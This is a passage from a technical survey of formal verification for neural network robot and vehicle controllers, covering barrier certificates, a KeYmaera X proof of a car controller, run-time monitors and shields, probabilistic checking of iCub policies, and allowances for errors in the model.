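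The final condition concerns only the network. It has the same form as the preconditions and postconditions for stateless networks, except that its precondition is a curve instead of a box. The model of the arm was used to choose the curve and the number 1.8.

Finding a suitable B is the hard part. Tuncali and colleagues automate it by simulating the closed loop from random starting points and fitting a quadratic function that decreases along every simulated movement. The SMT solver dReal, which accepts exponentials and trigonometric functions, then searches for a state where the function fails to decrease. If it finds one, they simulate from that state and fit the function again. Finally, they look for a level curve of the function, an ellipse, that encloses all the starting states and no unsafe ones. Like NeVer's loop, this one uses counterexamples, but it uses them to revise the certificate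 rather than the network.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows a straight line at constant speed, using tanh networks with between 10 and 1,000 hidden neurons. The proofs show that a car starting within 1 unit of the line, and pointing within about 11° of the line's direction, always stays within 5 units of it. The procedure took an average of 55 seconds with 10 neurons, 746 seconds with 300 and 153 seconds with 1,000. The time didn't rise steadily with network size, probably in part because the solver searches over the state variables, and this car has only two.

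Reachability requires a model that lets us compute bounds on the next state from bounds on the current state and command. A barrier certificate requires a model with a formula for the rate of change that a solver can analyze everywhere on the boundary. If the model is wrong, either proof may not apply to the real system.

### A network checked against a proved model of a car

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) first prove which decisions are safe for the car, without considering any particular network. They then check whether a network always makes one of those decisions.

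The network controls a car on a single lane behind another car and chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. The basic safety condition is that if both cars braked now, with the network's car at its weakest braking and the car ahead at its strongest, they would stop at least a car's length apart. For example, if both brake at 5 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs 90 m to stop and a car ahead at 20 m/s needs 40 m, so the gap must be at least 50 m plus a car's length.

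The controller makes a decision only once every T seconds or so, and the condition must allow for the distance the car covers until the next one. The same correction works for the robot joint. If the network commands an acceleration u for T seconds and the joint then brakes as hard as it can, it needs a distance of

vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/4

as long as it doesn't stop sooner. At 1 rad/s, with T = 0.1 s, this is 0.25 rad if the joint brakes immediately, 0.35 rad if it first coasts, and 0.47 rad if it first accelerates at 2 rad/s². With 0.3 rad left, the network may brake gently, but at no less than about 0.95 rad/s².

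If a decision passes this test, the joint will still have room to stop when the next decision is due. The argument repeats, so it covers any number of decisions. Prebet and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that their car never collides, however long the trip. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, ran all their proofs in about three minutes, not counting the work of designing them.

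The proved model yields a formula that separates acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones. A verifier then looks for an input for which the car could still stop safely but the network makes an unacceptable decision. Stopping distances contain squares of speeds, which most neural network verifiers don't accept, so the paper uses its own tool, NCubeV.

They checked two networks. They trained the first in the ordinary way in a public driving simulator. For the second, they made other cars brake hard far more often during training, and they reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons because verification time grows exponentially with network size.

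| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking car ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes simulated from those regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes simulated from those regions, car ahead braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network passed all 1,000 tests but still had thousands of faults. This is possible because 1,000 successes show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of such tests would fail. The verifier searched the rest of the input domain and found starting points that led to crashes in the simulator.

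A few of the simulated crashes seemed to contradict the proof. For the second network, 221 of them happened even when the car made an emergency stop. Prebet and colleagues traced these to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, they disappeared, while almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

The simulator's brake also differed from its written specification, so a proof about the specified brake would not have applied to it. In the default setting, the "brake" action lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would be given a new target of 15 m/s, and so speed up.

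### Checking commands at run time

The formula for acceptable decisions can also run alongside the network. Before each command takes effect, the software checks the command and the current state against the formula, and overrides the command if the check fails. Prebet and colleagues tried two versions. A monitor replaces an unacceptable decision with a fixed fallback, braking. A shield chooses the acceptable decision that the network ranks highest. With either in place, the first network's crashes fell from 996 in 1,000 to none.

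Unlike a clamp, this kind of run-time check depends on the state as well as the command. The monitor must override the command while the joint still has room to stop. Once the joint is 0.1 rad from its limit and moving toward it at 1 rad/s, no override can stop it in time.

There are strong practical reasons to check at run time. Evaluating one formula takes very little computation, the network can be any size, and retraining doesn't invalidate the check. By contrast, verification took hours for a network with 32 hidden neurons and ended without a proof.

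Proving a controller safe before use also has advantages. Prebet and colleagues point out that some applications have no obvious fallback. For example, an arm holding a full cup can't brake as hard as possible. They also value verification for finding faults that tests miss. A monitor hides such faults in use, and a network that needs constant overriding is probably a poor one. It makes sense to use both methods where possible, with verification to show how often the monitor is likely to act.

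Neither a monitor nor a safety proof ensures that the machine does its job. Marzari's *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* describes a mobile robot that usually reached its target, but formal verification found a situation in which it alternated between two movements forever. Adding an obstacle changed what the robot sensed and freed it. Stateless controllers are prone to such loops because a robot that returns to exactly the same state in unchanged surroundings will issue the same command again. Ruling them out requires proving that the robot eventually reaches its target, which is a different kind of property from safety.

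### Arms and manipulators

Work on robot arms has not yet combined a full-sized arm, a learned controller and a closed-loop proof, as the driving study does for a car.

*A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) uses the arm with the most joints, a simulated Kinova Gen3 with seven. The controller sets the torque in each joint as the arm follows a planned path, and the arm's deviation from that path stays within a preset limit throughout. If the limit is smaller than the distance from the path to the nearest obstacle, the arm can't hit anything. But the controller is a designed one, with no neural network.

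*Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) uses a network as the barrier function, not the controller, for a manipulator with a flexible link. The network has 153 stored parameters, but training sets only four of them independently. The SMT solver Z3 verified it in 5.35 seconds. A polynomial barrier for the same manipulator took 9.47 seconds with a different method.

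The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) explains that the safety theorem applies to an exact function. The guarantee extends to a learned barrier, a network that approximates this function, only if a separate step verifies that the network's output decreases where it should. The survey mentions one method whose experiments skipped that step.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) use reachability to plan a robot's movements. Their robot pushes a T-shaped object without gripping it, in simulation and on real hardware. For each plan it considers, the software computes a set containing every state the object could reach, given a limited error in the starting position. It then favours plans that do the task and keep this set small. The calculation runs on graphics processors, fast enough to repeat as the robot works.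 During training, a penalty on large reachable sets makes the networks easier to verify later. They also tested systems with up to 72 dimensions.

Formulas for pushing are hard to write because the result depends on friction and on exactly where the robot touches the object. Shen and Chou instead use a neural network to learn the object's motion. The computed set is guaranteed to contain whatever the learned model predicts, but this guarantee extends to the real object only if the model's errors are within the assumed limits. Calculations on the model alone cannot confirm that they are.

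### Probabilities on the iCub

The Genoa and Sassari group behind the PUMA study instead used probabilistic verification for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, on policies it had learned by trial and error. These policies choose actions at random, so a single bound on the output gives little information about safety.

Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, argue that including safety among the goals of learning is not enough to make a robot safe everywhere. Other learning methods produce deterministic policies, which they consider less flexible or less effective. They propose keeping the stochastic policy, stating its safety requirement in a probabilistic logic, and repairing the policy automatically if it doesn't meet that requirement.

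A made-up example shows the calculation. Suppose a robot is reaching for an object next to an obstacle. At each step, the probability is 0.60 that it reaches the object, 0.02 that it hits the obstacle, and 0.38 that it stays nearby and tries again. The probability p of an eventual collision satisfies

p = 0.02 + 0.38p

so p = 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. If the requirement is at most 1%, the policy fails. A repair could make the risky action rarer, so that the robot hits the obstacle with probability 0.005 and tries again with probability 0.395. Then p is about 0.8%, and the policy passes.

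Unlike the PUMA proof, this result is about movements, because it follows the robot through as many steps as the task takes. But a policy that passes may still hit the obstacle in one reach out of 120, whereas a barrier certificate rules out collisions altogether. Pathak and colleagues add that their method works only under certain restrictions on the state space. Model checking usually requires dividing a continuous joint angle into ranges, and the result is then only as good as the estimated probabilities of moving between those ranges.

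### From the model to the machine

The joint in the opening example needs 0.25 rad to stop if the model is exactly right. Modest errors add up quickly:

| Allowance, added to those above it | Distance needed (rad) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.250 |
| A heavy load reduces braking to 1.6 rad/s² | 0.313 |
| The speed sensor reads 5% too low | 0.345 |
| Commands take effect 0.05 s late | 0.397 |
| The angle sensor is wrong by 0.01 rad | 0.407 |

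A proof that used the original figure would allow this joint to start braking far too late. Proving safety for a range of machines instead of one fixes this. Prebet and colleagues let the car's braking power and reaction time vary within limits, and Kochdumper and colleagues include unknown disturbances of limited size. But the joint in the table then has to brake early even when nothing is wrong, starting from 1 rad/s at more than one and a half times the ideal distance.

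The limits must also be measured, and friction is harder to measure than the weight of a link because it changes with temperature and wear. Friction usually helps a joint stop, so a cautious proof can omit it from braking distance calculations, but it also makes small movements less predictable.

People are the hardest part of the surroundings to model, because one can assume only a top speed for them. Suppose a person may approach at 2 m/s, and the hand is 0.8 m from a joint that turns at 1 rad/s. The joint takes half a second to stop, during which the person covers 1 m and the hand moves up to 0.2 m. The arm must therefore start braking when the person is 1.2 m away, plus an allowance for sensor errors and delay. To work closer to people, it has to move more slowly.

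*No Free Checker* describes a planning method that suits this situation. Every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, and the robot starts a new plan only after verifying it. If no new plan passes, the robot finishes the last verified one and stands still. This works well as long as standing still is safe, but an arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table has to move away.
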